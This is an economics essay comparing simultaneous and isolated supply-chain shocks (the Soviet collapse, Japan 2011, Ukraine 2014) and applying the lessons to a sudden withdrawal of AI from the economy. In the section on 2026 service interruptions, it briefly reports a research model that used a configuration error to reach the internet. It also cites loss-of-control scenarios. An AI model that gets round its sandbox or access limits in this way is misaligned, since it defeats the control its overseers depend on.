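A tractor factory that loses only its engine supplier can usually switch to another engine plant, but if all suppliers are hit at once, that plant may have no steel. An economy therefore probably recovers more slowly when all its linked sectors fail together than when only a few do.

Models of supply networks support the claim that damage spread across many suppliers does more harm than the same amount concentrated in one place, but only under certain conditions. In some cases, concentrated damage does more harm. Evidence from real disruptions is consistent with the claim but doesn't establish it. The Soviet collapse was larger and lasted longer than the isolated shocks that economists have studied in detail, and courts, banks and currencies failed along with the suppliers.

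### A threshold in long supply chains

*Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2021) shows how a slight drop in reliability across a whole economy could stop nearly all production. In the paper's model, each firm needs m inputs made to its own specifications and has n possible suppliers for each. Each link to a supplier works with probability x. A link can fail if, for example, a shipment gets lost, or the supplier misunderstands the order or can't get credit. A firm can produce if, for every input, it has at least one working link to a supplier that can also produce. Those suppliers need inputs too, and so on back to firms that use only standard goods.

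If a share r of suppliers can produce, the chance that their customer can produce follows in four steps:

1. A particular supplier delivers if it can produce and the link to it works. The chance of that is xr.
2. The chance that all n suppliers of one input fail to deliver is (1 − xr)^n.
3. The chance that at least one of them delivers is 1 − (1 − xr)^n.
4. The firm needs this to happen for all m inputs, which has a chance of (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m.

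In a very long chain, customers and suppliers are in the same position, so the share that can produce must be the same for both:

r = (1 − (1 − xr)^n)^m

Suppose every firm, including the suppliers, needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. If each supply link works 90 percent of the time, 97 percent of firms can produce. If the links work about 84.4 percent of the time (exactly 27/32), 79 percent can. If they work any less often, no firm can produce.

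The drop is so sudden because losses build up along the chain. When links work 85 percent of the time, 96 percent of firms can produce one step away from the standard goods, 93 percent at the second step and 91 percent at the third, and the share eventually settles at 86 percent. If links work only 84 percent of the time, the share keeps falling because each step loses slightly more than the spare suppliers can make up for.

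The table compares this case with three others, all with two possible suppliers for each input. In the last column, firms buy on an open market, where they approach only suppliers that can produce.

| Chance that each link works | Two inputs, very long chain | Two inputs, ten steps | One input, very long chain | Two inputs, open market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| 85% | 86% | 87% | 97% | 96% |
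| 84% | 0% | 83% | 96% | 95% |
| 80% | 0% | 42% | 94% | 92% |
| 70% | 0% | under 1% | 82% | 83% |
| 60% | 0% | under 1% | 56% | 71% |

When each firm needs only one specialised input, the share of working firms falls gradually and reaches zero only when links work half the time. The share doesn't drop suddenly on an open market either, because a firm doesn't use its two attempts on suppliers that have already stopped working.

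The model is limited in that its sudden drop occurs only in very long chains, as the third column shows. When links work 84 percent of the time, 83 percent of firms can still produce after ten steps. Output in a ten-step chain falls steeply as links become less reliable, but a tiny drop in reliability doesn't destroy it.

Spare suppliers lower the threshold considerably. With two inputs and two possible suppliers for each, the threshold is 84 percent. It falls to 65 percent with a third supplier for each input and to 52 percent with a fourth. Needing a third input, with two suppliers for each, raises it to 90 percent.

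### Was the Soviet economy near such a threshold?

Elliott and colleagues give the Soviet transition as an example of a shock that makes every supply link less reliable, citing evidence from Blanchard and Kremer. The example is reasonable because planners had made suppliers throughout the economy deliver, and every link became less reliable when the planners lost that power.

But many Soviet factories had, or knew of, only one supplier for an input. Elliott and colleagues leave this case out because a very long chain with single suppliers would almost never work. A short chain can work, but it is fragile. If every firm needs two inputs and has one supplier for each, a five-step chain contains 62 links, and all of them have to work. If each link is 99 percent reliable, 54 percent of firms at the end of such chains can produce, but this falls to 15 percent if each link is 97 percent reliable.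 An economy like this could lose most of its output without crossing any threshold.

Real Soviet industry was less brittle than that. On Shleifer and Vishny's figures, almost a quarter of enterprises were already breaking delivery contracts in 1987, when output was still rising. This is the share of enterprises that broke contracts, not the share of deliveries that failed, so it can't be used as a value of x. But it suggests that Soviet factories could cope with a lot of unreliable supply as long as the rest of the system worked. A late delivery did less harm than a missing one, and most factories had stocks and a fixer who could track down supplies.

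The model also explains why market economies might end up close to the threshold. Firms choose how much to spend on keeping their links reliable, for instance by visiting suppliers and querying odd orders. This spending is pointless if suppliers hardly ever produce, and a firm can save money by cutting it if they nearly always do. No firm counts the benefit to its customers' customers, so in the model reliability can fall to the threshold and stay there under a range of conditions. A planner who wanted to maximise total output would always spend enough to keep reliability above it.

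This argument doesn't apply well to the Soviet Union, where enterprises didn't choose their suppliers and depended on orders from above to keep deliveries coming. The model therefore gives no reason to think that Soviet industry was near a threshold in 1990.

### The same damage, spread out or concentrated

The formula can also compare two shocks that break the same number of links. Suppose an economy consists of five regions of equal size, each with very long supply chains and no trade with the others. Every firm needs two inputs and has two possible suppliers for each. One shock makes links 4 percentage points less reliable in every region. The other makes links 20 points less reliable in one region and leaves the other four unaffected.

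| Links working before the shock | Firms producing before | After damage spread evenly | After damage in one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| 95% | 99% | 97% | 80% |

In the first row, spreading the damage evenly pushes all five regions below the threshold, while concentrating it stops only one. In the second row, every region has enough spare capacity to absorb a small loss, so concentrating the damage is much worse. A shock that hits all firms at once is more harmful only if it uses up the spare capacity that would otherwise contain it.

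These results assume that the regions don't depend on each other. If the damaged region made something that the other four needed and couldn't get elsewhere, production would stop in all five. Elliott and colleagues find a similar "weakest link" effect in a version of the model with different kinds of products. When one product is at its threshold, a small shock to it stops production of that product and of every product that depends on it, directly or through other firms.

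A shock to one input can therefore do widespread damage. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (Elliott and Jackson, 2025) estimates the damage in the short run, when firms can't change suppliers and prices don't adjust, and in the long run, once both can change. Its example is computer chips, a market of about $500 billion. If chipmakers become 5 percent less productive, chips cost about 5 percent more in the long run, a loss of $25 billion. But in the short run, a 5 percent shortage of chips stops production of 5 percent of the final goods that contain them. All goods containing chips are worth about $5 trillion, so the loss is $250 billion, ten times as much.

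For a single input, it matters whether all its suppliers fail or only some. The larger figure is an upper limit, which losses reach when the shock hits every producer of an input and all the firms that make a given product need the same inputs. Losses are smaller if some buyers also have a supplier that the shock missed, or if some manufacturers can do without the input.

However, the effects of shortages can overlap. If a factory that normally makes 100 tractors a year receives 10 percent fewer engines, it makes 90. If it also receives 10 percent fewer tyres that year, it still makes 90, because it doesn't have the engines for any more. Had the two shortages come in different years, it would have lost 20 tractors in total. Simultaneous shortages do more damage if they hit different factories, so that one has no engines and another has no tyres.

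### Why recovery might stall

Even when several shortages reduce output no more than one would, they can take longer to repair. If a factory is missing one input, and its supplier has an even chance of restarting each year, the factory has an even chance of reopening within a year. If it is missing ten inputs from ten such suppliers, it has only a 26 percent chance of having them all back after three years, and the chance doesn't pass 50 percent until four years have gone by. This assumes that the suppliers recover independently. If they also need parts from each other, each may wait for the others, and recovery takes longer.

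Elliott and colleagues define the short run as the time during which firms can't change how reliable their links are, probably several quarters. After that, firms can invest in their links again and production can resume. But they might instead stop investing, since a link to a supplier that can't produce isn't worth maintaining, and the damage could then outlast the shock.

*Search Complementarities, Aggregate Fluctuations, and Fiscal Policy* (Fernández-Villaverde, Mandelman and colleagues, 2024) studies a similar problem in the search for new partners. In its model, makers of parts and makers of finished goods have to find each other before they can sell anything, and a firm's search is more likely to succeed if potential partners are searching too. A foundry that advertises its castings gains little if no engine plant is looking for them.

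An invented example shows how this could make a widespread shock last longer than an isolated one. Suppose a search costs 3 and a new partnership is worth 20. Searching raises a firm's chance of finding a partner by 20 percentage points if all potential partners are searching, by 10 points if none are, and by an amount in between if only some are.

1. When everyone searches, a search brings in 4 on average (20 percent of 20). That is more than it costs, so everyone keeps searching.
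2. An isolated shock forces 30 percent of firms to stop. A search by one of the other firms now brings in 3.4, so they continue. When the shock has passed, the firms that stopped find it worthwhile to search again.
3. A wider shock forces 60 percent of firms to stop. A search now brings in only 2.8, so the others stop as well. After the shock has passed, a firm that searched alone would gain 2 at a cost of 3, so nobody starts again.

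In the full model, the shock is a temporary fall in how much firms value future profits. After a 17 percent fall, firms search less for partners for a while, and the economy returns to normal. After an 18 percent fall, they stop searching, so old partnerships end faster than new ones form. Output drops by about 16 percent and stays low until a large favourable shock makes searching worthwhile again. Production doesn't stop entirely, because some firms find partners without searching.

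American data for 2003–21 give some support to the idea that firms search more productively when other firms are searching too. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues measured search by the number of employees in purchasing and in sales. When an industry expanded its purchasing staff, its firms tended to gain more suppliers, and the gain was larger if the industries that supplied it were also expanding their sales staff. This pattern held after the researchers adjusted for the general state of each industry.

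The model fits some of what happened in Russia. If Ickes is right that firms there searched very little for new partners, each firm had less reason to search because few others were searching. The director in Voronezh might have found the supplier across the street sooner if the supplier had been looking for customers. Roland and Verdier assume the opposite, that a good partner is harder to find when many firms are searching. We don't know which effect was stronger in the 1990s.

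The search model has clear limits as an explanation of the Soviet collapse. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues fitted it to the American economy, and its shock is not a loss of suppliers. Ordinary falls in productivity stop the search in their model only if they are permanent. Even in the model's full slump, output falls far less than it did in Russia. The model could help explain why Russian firms were slow to form new links, but something else must have broken most of the old ones.

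In this model, government purchases can give private firms that have stopped looking for partners a reason to look again, and each extra dollar of public spending can then raise output by as much as $1.37. When firms are already searching hard, the same dollar adds as little as 25 cents. The Russian government did the opposite in 1992, when it slashed its weapons purchases.

### Japan after the 2011 earthquake

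Economies regularly absorb isolated disruptions. Elliott and colleagues cite an industry count of 1,069 supply chain disruptions worldwide in six months of 2018. A single failure can still badly hurt an individual firm. In 1998, strikes at two General Motors parts plants shut down about 100 other parts plants and 26 assembly plants, and cost the company $2.83 billion in earnings. In 2000, a fire at a Philips semiconductor plant cut off the phone maker Ericsson from essential components. Ericsson lost hundreds of millions of dollars in sales and later left the mobile phone business, but phones remained easy to buy because other companies made them.

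The earthquake and tsunami that struck north-eastern Japan in March 2011 were a much larger isolated shock. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2021), in *Supply Chain Disruptions*, traced the damage from firms in the disaster area to their suppliers and customers, and then to those firms' own partners. Using a model of the whole economy, they estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in total.

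Most of that loss occurred outside the disaster area, at firms whose own factories were untouched. According to Elliott and Jackson, the local damage accounted for less than 0.1 points, even including disruption that spread between firms within the area. In an early version of their study, Carvalho and colleagues found that firm closures in the disaster area reduced sales growth even at customers two or three steps down the supply chain.

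Firms with at least one supplier or customer in the disaster area had sales only 3 to 4 percent lower in the following year. These firms also tended to form new links. The effects faded, though slowly according to Elliott and Jackson, and the damage was still measurable over the year after the earthquake.

How well firms adjust seems to depend on how long they have to find replacements. Elliott and Jackson compare the Japanese results with research on American firms by the economists Jean-Noël Barrot and Julien Sauvagnat. Within a quarter, firms could hardly replace a missing input, but over a year they could to some extent. This is what one would expect if most alternative suppliers are still working, but it doesn't show how long adjustment takes when they aren't.

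Japan is therefore a useful example of an isolated shock that spread widely but did limited damage. Conditions there were also very favourable, because the country was rich, its banks and courts kept working, and many of the damaged plants could reopen.

### Ukraine after 2014

The conflict that began in Ukraine in 2014 was also confined to certain regions, but trade with those regions did not recover. Russia annexed Crimea, and Russian-backed separatists took control of parts of Donetsk and Luhansk, an area of heavy industry known as the Donbas. Crimea and the Donbas had produced about 18 percent of Ukraine's GDP. By 2016, firms elsewhere in the country had stopped almost all rail trade with the areas Ukraine had lost.

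Before the conflict, 54 percent of the firms that Korovkin and colleagues followed outside these areas had traded with those areas. After 2014, these firms' sales fell by 17 percent on average compared with firms without such trade. They were also 7 percentage points more likely to stop reporting sales in a given year, which may mean that some had closed. The gap was still growing in 2018, when the sales data end.

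The 17 percent figure compares one group of firms with another, so it doesn't show that Ukrainian output was 17 percent lower or that the economy as a whole wasn't recovering. If a furniture maker in Kyiv can't get steel from Donetsk and a competitor in Lviv takes over its customers, the gap between the two firms widens even though the country makes as much furniture as before.

Firms that had bought heavily from the conflict areas looked for replacements. Their number of suppliers elsewhere rose by roughly 6 to 10 percent in the first two years, then partly fell back. This made up for only a fraction of what they had lost, since on average almost half their supplies had come from the conflict areas. Many then lost customers in peaceful parts of the country, probably because they could no longer deliver reliably. Firms that had sold heavily to the conflict areas passed the loss on by buying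 less from suppliers elsewhere.

Korovkin and colleagues used a model of Ukraine's production network to estimate the effect on the whole economy. In their simulations, cutting off the conflict areas reduced output per person in the rest of the country by 5.5 percent, or by 8.4 percent if firms could not change partners. The measured fall in provinces outside Crimea and the Donbas was 11 percent between 2013 and 2016, so the broken links could account for about half of it.

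The difference between the two simulations is probably the best available estimate of how much replacement suppliers help after a large isolated shock. Being able to switch prevented about a third of the loss. With no ability to switch, the fall would have been 8.4 percent instead of 5.5 percent, which is still far smaller than the falls of the 1990s.

Despite this result, replacements may matter a lot when everyone is hit. In the 8.4 percent simulation, firms can't change partners, but most of their existing partners are still working. A firm can also make up for a lost supplier by buying more from other suppliers in the same industry. Elliott and colleagues assume instead that a firm stops if it can't get every one of its inputs. These assumptions make sudden collapse unlikely in the Ukrainian model and possible in the other one. A Soviet engine plant in 1992 was presumably somewhere between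 the two, depending on how many of its parts fitted only one engine.

### What the comparison can and can't test

The table sets the two isolated shocks beside the Soviet collapse.

| | Japan, 2011 | Ukraine, 2014 | Successor states, 1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners lost | Firms in the disaster area | Firms in Crimea and part of the Donbas | Firms in other republics and Comecon, and many at home |
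| Duration | Mostly temporary | Lasting | Mostly lasting |
| Courts, banks and currency | In place | In place, though under strain | New, weak or changing |
| Loss of output | 0.47 points off GDP growth | 5.5% outside the conflict areas (simulated) | 35–72% of GDP in seven countries |
| Recovery | Effects faded slowly over the next year | Exposed firms still falling behind in 2018 | 2003 in Belarus, 2007 in Russia, not by 2023 in Ukraine |

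The table gives only limited support to the claim. The shock that hit nearly everyone did by far the most damage and took the longest to overcome, but the shocks also differ in almost every other way. Those in Japan and Ukraine were both isolated, yet sales at firms with direct links fell about five times as much in Ukraine, and the effect had not begun to fade after four years. Korovkin and colleagues suggest that this is because the Ukrainian shock was larger and more persistent. Size and duration can evidently make a great difference without any change in how many sectors a shock hits.

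Ukraine's output fell much further in the 1990s than after 2014, and the larger loss of trade might alone explain much of the difference. Before the 2014 conflict, the average firm outside the lost areas sent 9 percent of its shipments there and received 10 percent of its supplies from there, and nearly all of this trade ended. In 1988, the republics other than Russia delivered between 31 and 67 percent of their national income, on the Soviet measure, to other republics. If that trade fell by 65 percent, the average for the successor states, they lost customers for roughly 20 to 44 percent of what they produced. That is two to five times the loss in 2014, without counting lost Comecon trade or broken domestic supply links. Ukraine's GDP fell by 59 percent in the 1990s, about five times the 11 percent fall outside Crimea and the Donbas after 2014.

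This comparison is very rough because shipments and national income are different things, the Soviet measure left out many services, and the later fall covers three years instead of nine. Still, it shows that output could have fallen much further in the 1990s simply because the shock was bigger. The figures are too crude to show whether simultaneous failure made the damage grow faster than the shock itself.

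The other differences also made suppliers easier to replace in 2015 than in 1992. A Ukrainian factory in 2015 could sign a contract with a new supplier, pay in the national currency through a bank that could send money across the country, and import a part if nobody at home made it. A factory in 1992 often could do none of these things. Some of these failures were part of the same simultaneous shock, so it isn't obvious that a fair test should exclude them. But a sudden loss of suppliers in every industry would have different effects in a country with a working payment system.

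Government policy also affected how long the shock lasted. Russia's overvalued rouble, for example, held back its factories until 1998 regardless of the state of their supply links, so part of the country's slow recovery had nothing to do with how many sectors had failed at once.

Countries that went through the Soviet breakup offer a better comparison for recovery, because they all faced a simultaneous shock. Yet output stopped falling six years earlier in Latvia than in Ukraine. Economies disrupted on nearly every side could stop shrinking within a few years or take most of a decade, so simultaneity can't by itself determine how fast an economy recovers.

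The Baltic states could move much of their trade to Western customers, whom the shock had not affected. A Latvian firm could still sell to a German customer when firms at home were failing together, because the collapse was limited to one part of the wider European economy. A machine plant in eastern Ukraine that sold tractors only to Soviet farms and needed parts built to Soviet designs had far fewer alternative customers and suppliers. The models predict this difference, since a spare supplier or customer is useful only if the same shock doesn't disable it. However, the Baltic states also had better law enforcement and more foreign investment, so we can't tell from their recovery how much of the difference came from having partners abroad.

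## What does the collapse suggest about withdrawing AI from a whole economy?

Suppose that many sectors come to rely on AI systems, and that governments or AI companies then switch them off within days or months because they have failed or turned out to be unsafe. Hospitals, banks, wholesalers and their suppliers would all lose the same tool at about the same time. The Soviet collapse suggests that recovery would be slower than after a separate failure at one firm, because the organizations that could normally fill the gap would be in trouble too. The collapse is a poor guide to how far output would fall, because AI in late 2026 mostly does work inside firms, whereas Soviet planners managed the links between them.

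Published work on dependence on AI doesn't seem to compare it with the Soviet breakup, so the argument here is by analogy and is not an established view. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI to power grids, which nobody can shut off without immense damage, and predicts that switching AI off will become increasingly damaging. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that an organisation with the legal right and technical means to disable a system may still find it hard to do so because it has no workable alternative. *Deployment Corrections* (2023) warned that companies might become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products depended on it.

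Some published scenarios are far more extreme. In one from *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), AI runs and maintains all machinery and then stops, and people have to rebuild with their own labour. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) includes a milder one, in which countries remove AI from critical infrastructure after it disrupts the electricity supply, and public services get worse. The *Playbook* estimates the cost of the blackouts but not the cost of removing AI.

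### How many firms use AI, and how much?

The US Census Bureau's survey found that 22 percent of American firms used AI in July 2026. Other surveys give much higher figures. The National Bureau of Economic Research surveyed executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia around the end of 2025, and 69 percent of the firms used some form of AI, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). A US Chamber of Commerce survey found that 66 percent of small businesses used AI, according to Texas Border Business' *How Digital Innovation Is Reshaping U.S. Small Businesses* (2026). The highest figure, 86 percent, comes from a survey of 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs programme for small businesses, reported in The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026).

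Part of the gap exists because the surveys asked different questions of different people. The NBER figure includes older kinds of machine learning as well as chatbots, and people who sign up for a business programme are probably keener than average on new tools. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* reports that some economists thought the Census Bureau's question was too restrictive.

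The surveys agree more closely on how deeply firms use AI, and they suggest that most don't use it very deeply. Only 15 percent of the Goldman Sachs alumni had fully integrated it into their core operations. The executives in the NBER survey used it for about an hour and a half a week, and 89 percent saw no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives thought it had raised sales per employee by 0.29 percent. If withdrawing AI only reversed that gain, the loss would be far smaller than the 43 percent fall in Russia's GDP.

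But removing a tool can cost more than the tool added, because firms reorganise around it. Suppose a builder replaces its bookkeeper with AI and saves 2 percent of its costs. If the AI disappears, the builder loses more than that 2 percent, because nobody does the accounts until somebody new takes over. PYMNTS's *New Data Shows Small Businesses Use AI to Grow Without Hiring* reports that 44 percent of small businesses used AI frequently, and that 26 percent had responded to AI by skipping a full-time hire, ending a contract, cutting hours or laying somebody off.

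Owners expect some harm from losing access. In the Chamber of Commerce survey, 78 percent of those using AI said limiting it would slow their growth. The Chamber lobbies for business, though, and slower growth is much milder than a stoppage.

Software companies depend on AI more than these averages suggest. *OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude spark coding revolution* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers at major technology companies say they no longer write code themselves.

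### What happened when AI services stopped in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two new models from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Claude Fable 5, the one open to the public, was offline for about 18 days, until 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

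Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that automated work stopped mid-task and that companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Customers could also use Anthropic's older models, which the order did not affect (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, 2026). The shock was isolated, and close substitutes were available. It was also mild, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and hardly any firm could have rebuilt its work around it.

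Substitutes were available because the government's order covered only two models. If the government had acted on a flaw common to all advanced models, the rivals would have gone offline too. Firms running freely downloadable models on their own computers might have carried on, which would soften the economic shock but defeat the purpose of a withdrawal for safety reasons.

We can learn less from OpenAI's pause in September 2026, because it mainly affected OpenAI. After a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet, the company stopped training its most capable models and running them internally with software tools. It resumed training on 1 October (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), after an 11-day pause (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). During an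 earlier pause in August, OpenAI's product work and most of its deployment continued (eWeek, *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach*). Customers seem to have had little or nothing to replace during either pause.

Most outages are isolated too. Claude failed on 27 July 2026 and was back within an hour, according to the OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026). Briefly's *Claude outages lay bare software developers' growing reliance on AI* describes a developer who switched to non-coding tasks during another outage because he thought writing code by hand might be slower.

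The failures of 3 September 2026 came closer to a simultaneous shock. ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, all had outages that morning, which Walker (2026) calls unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Claude had problems for almost three hours, and all three services had problems at the same time for at least half an hour, judging by the times in Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) and the Slovenian magazine Monitor's *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026).

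During that half hour, Claude was not a reliable backup for ChatGPT. Cursor, a coding tool, had problems even though it runs on models from several companies. It blamed the simultaneous trouble at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*.

Nobody has confirmed a common cause. But SpaceXAI apologised to "compute partners" affected by an outage at its Memphis data centre, so at least some other companies relied on the same site. Customers who split their work among several AI services may depend on one set of machines without knowing it.

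None of these interruptions removed every substitute for long enough to test whether firms could work without AI. Monitor remarked that, surprisingly, the world did not stop, but a Soviet tractor works could also have managed for a morning without deliveries by using its stocks.

### Firms would still know their suppliers

If a tractor factory lost its AI tools today, its managers would still know their engine supplier, and the supplier would still have a reason to sell to them. The loss would be more like losing some of the office staff than losing Gossnab. Each firm would get less done, but it wouldn't have to find new partners and bargain with them, so there is no obvious reason to expect the failures in Blanchard and Kremer's models.

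Most current uses are of this kind. The most common uses in the PYMNTS survey are customer service, marketing, bookkeeping and sales. Two of these involve contact with other firms, but a person can handle that contact instead.

The difference would disappear if AI agents chose suppliers, negotiated prices and placed orders, and no employee knew the suppliers. Switching off the agents would then remove much of what firms knew about their production network. A purchasing manager would probably still have a record of past orders, which is more than many Soviet directors had when they looked for a new supplier. The record would help less if the agents had switched suppliers every week to get a better price, because the firm would have hundreds of names and no long-standing relationship with any of them.

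A withdrawal would still hit suppliers and customers together, as the Soviet breakup did. AI companies would buy far fewer chips and much less electricity, so some of their suppliers would lose their main customers. They would be in the position of a Soviet steel mill that supplied a tank factory with no more orders, and it wouldn't help them that other firms remembered how to work without AI.

### Money, contracts and courts

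Unlike after the Soviet breakup, firms would still have a working currency and courts after an AI withdrawal. A wholesaler overwhelmed by paperwork could borrow to hire more staff, and the money its customers owed would keep most of its value while it waited to be paid.

This difference depends on whether banks can work without AI. A bank that relied on AI to check payments for fraud, and had too few people to check them by hand, would have to let payments through unchecked or delay them. Long delays would bring back some of the problems of 1992, although without the inflation that made waiting so expensive.

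Arrears could also build up while the banks were working normally. A firm that lost the AI that did its bookkeeping might send out its bills a month late, and so pay its own suppliers a month late. A short-term loan would cover the gap if banks could process many applications at once.

Contracts would protect firms less than usual if everyone missed deliveries for the same reason. A hospital can sue one late supplier, but suing all of them would take years and wouldn't produce any drugs in the meantime.

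### How well do people work after AI help ends?

Unlike Soviet directors in 1992, most people who use AI at work in 2026 have an earlier routine to go back to, because they did the same job without it a few years ago. Several studies have tested what happens when people lose AI help, though mostly over very short periods.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes a reading comprehension experiment with 168 people, about half of whom had AI help at first. Everyone then did the last three problems alone. Those who had lost AI help solved 76 percent of these problems, while those who had never had it solved 89 percent and skipped fewer. Earlier experiments with mathematical problems gave a similar result. But the control group had just practised working alone, so the gap may partly reflect the other group's lack of practice rather than a loss of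 ability.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles in three rounds and could ask for AI help only in the second. In the third round, those who had asked for help got 3.42 items right per minute, against 3.86 for those who hadn't. This 11 percent gap is weaker evidence, since people who found the puzzles hard may have been more likely to ask. People also did better with AI than they later did alone, so a manager who judged staff by their work with AI would overestimate how well they could work without it.

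Experienced professionals may lose skill too. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites a study of 19 experienced endoscopists who used AI for 12 weeks to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When they worked without AI again, their detection rate was 21 percent lower.

Park and colleagues built a model of how such skills fade. H is a person's skill as a share of the maximum, and D is the share of tasks left to AI:

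change in H = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning, which takes practice and so stops when AI does every task. It is also slow for people who have little skill to build on. The second part is forgetting. The parameters α and β set the speed of learning and forgetting, and ε, set at 0.01, lets people learn a little even when they have no skill. Park and colleagues chose a β of 0.02 per week to match the endoscopists' decline. At that rate, a doctor who left every case to AI would lose half the skill in about 35 weeks.

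The paper also argues that removing the AI cannot restore skill once it is almost gone, but its own equation does not support so strong a conclusion. After a complete withdrawal, D is zero and people practise on every task. Getting from no skill to 95 percent then takes nearly five times as long as getting there from 79 percent, so recovery is slow but possible. The forgetting rate also comes from a single measurement for each profession, so the model is more useful for illustrating the danger than for estimating its size.

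The equation also leaves out the need for teachers. If one hospital's doctors lose a skill, they can relearn it from doctors elsewhere, but that gets much harder if doctors everywhere have stopped practising it.

The advantage of remembering earlier methods will shrink as people retire. The firms in the PYMNTS survey were about four times as likely to skip a hire as to lay somebody off. A firm may be able to rehire a bookkeeper it laid off last year, but skipping the hire leaves it with no trained person to call back. If firms keep skipping junior hires for 20 years, few people may be left who ever did the work by hand. Soviet industry lost skills differently in the 1990s, when some of its designers and machinists left their trades.

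### A hospital without AI

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a hospital treats 1,000 patients a week and uses AI to write up notes, book appointments and draft letters. A laboratory runs its tests and a wholesaler supplies its drugs, and both use AI for their own paperwork. Without AI, the hospital's staff could do the paperwork for only 800 patients a week. Each temporary clerk could handle another 10 patients' paperwork, and 50 such clerks are looking for work in the city.

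Suppose first that only the hospital loses AI, perhaps because of a dispute with its provider:

1. The hospital needs 20 more clerks and can hire them from the 50 who are available.
2. The laboratory and the wholesaler work as usual, so test results and drugs arrive on time.
3. Within a few weeks, the hospital is treating 1,000 patients again, though at a higher cost.

Now suppose that everyone loses AI:

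1. The laboratory, the wholesaler and every other organisation in the city also drop to 80 percent of their normal work. Together with the hospital, they want to hire 200 clerks.
2. If they share the 50 clerks evenly, each gets a quarter of what it needs. The hospital gets 5 and can do the paperwork for 850 patients.
3. The laboratory and the wholesaler also get back to 85 percent.
4. If all three give priority to the same patients, the hospital can treat 850. If the delays fall on patients at random, only 61 percent (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85) get their paperwork, tests and drugs on time, and the hospital treats about 614.

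The hospital lost the same tool in both cases, but in the second it can't hire enough clerks to make up for the loss. Suppose each experienced clerk can train one newcomer in three months without doing less work. The city would then have 100 clerks after three months and the 200 it needs after six, so recovery would take half a year instead of a few weeks. Higher wages might bring retired clerks back sooner, but they might also draw clerks to banks and insurers that can pay more, which would leave the hospital with fewer than five.

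Even the second case is much milder than what happened to Soviet factories, because the hospital keeps its laboratory and wholesaler and can pay both. Ukrainian firms that had to replace lost suppliers after 2014 faced a harder task in that respect.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that everyone can still do 80 percent of the work. If the laboratory's equipment could not run without AI, the hospital would get no test results, and extra clerks would not help patients who needed tests. The laboratory would be as essential and as hard to replace as the only plant supplying engines to a Soviet tractor factory.

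Patient counts also don't measure a decline in quality. If the hospital's endoscopists find a fifth fewer adenomas, it might examine as many people as before but leave in place growths it would once have removed. If only this hospital had lost AI, it could send difficult cases to one that still had it.

### Could a withdrawal happen in stages?

A government with enough time could borrow from dual-track reform. Firms would keep using AI for their existing commitments and do new work without it, so that staff could practise before they had to do everything themselves. As in China, the state would have to enforce the rules, because a firm that secretly kept using AI could undercut its competitors.

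This approach doesn't help if a system has already failed or is too dangerous to run for another month. Firms would then have to rely on whatever they had prepared. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent fallback systems, people who keep the necessary expertise, and tested transition procedures. In Park and colleagues' simulations of how skills fade, requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserved 92 percent more skill than the baseline.

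Firms will probably prepare too little if left to themselves. A laboratory that trains its staff to work by hand pays for all the training, but much of the benefit goes to the hospitals that would otherwise wait for its results.
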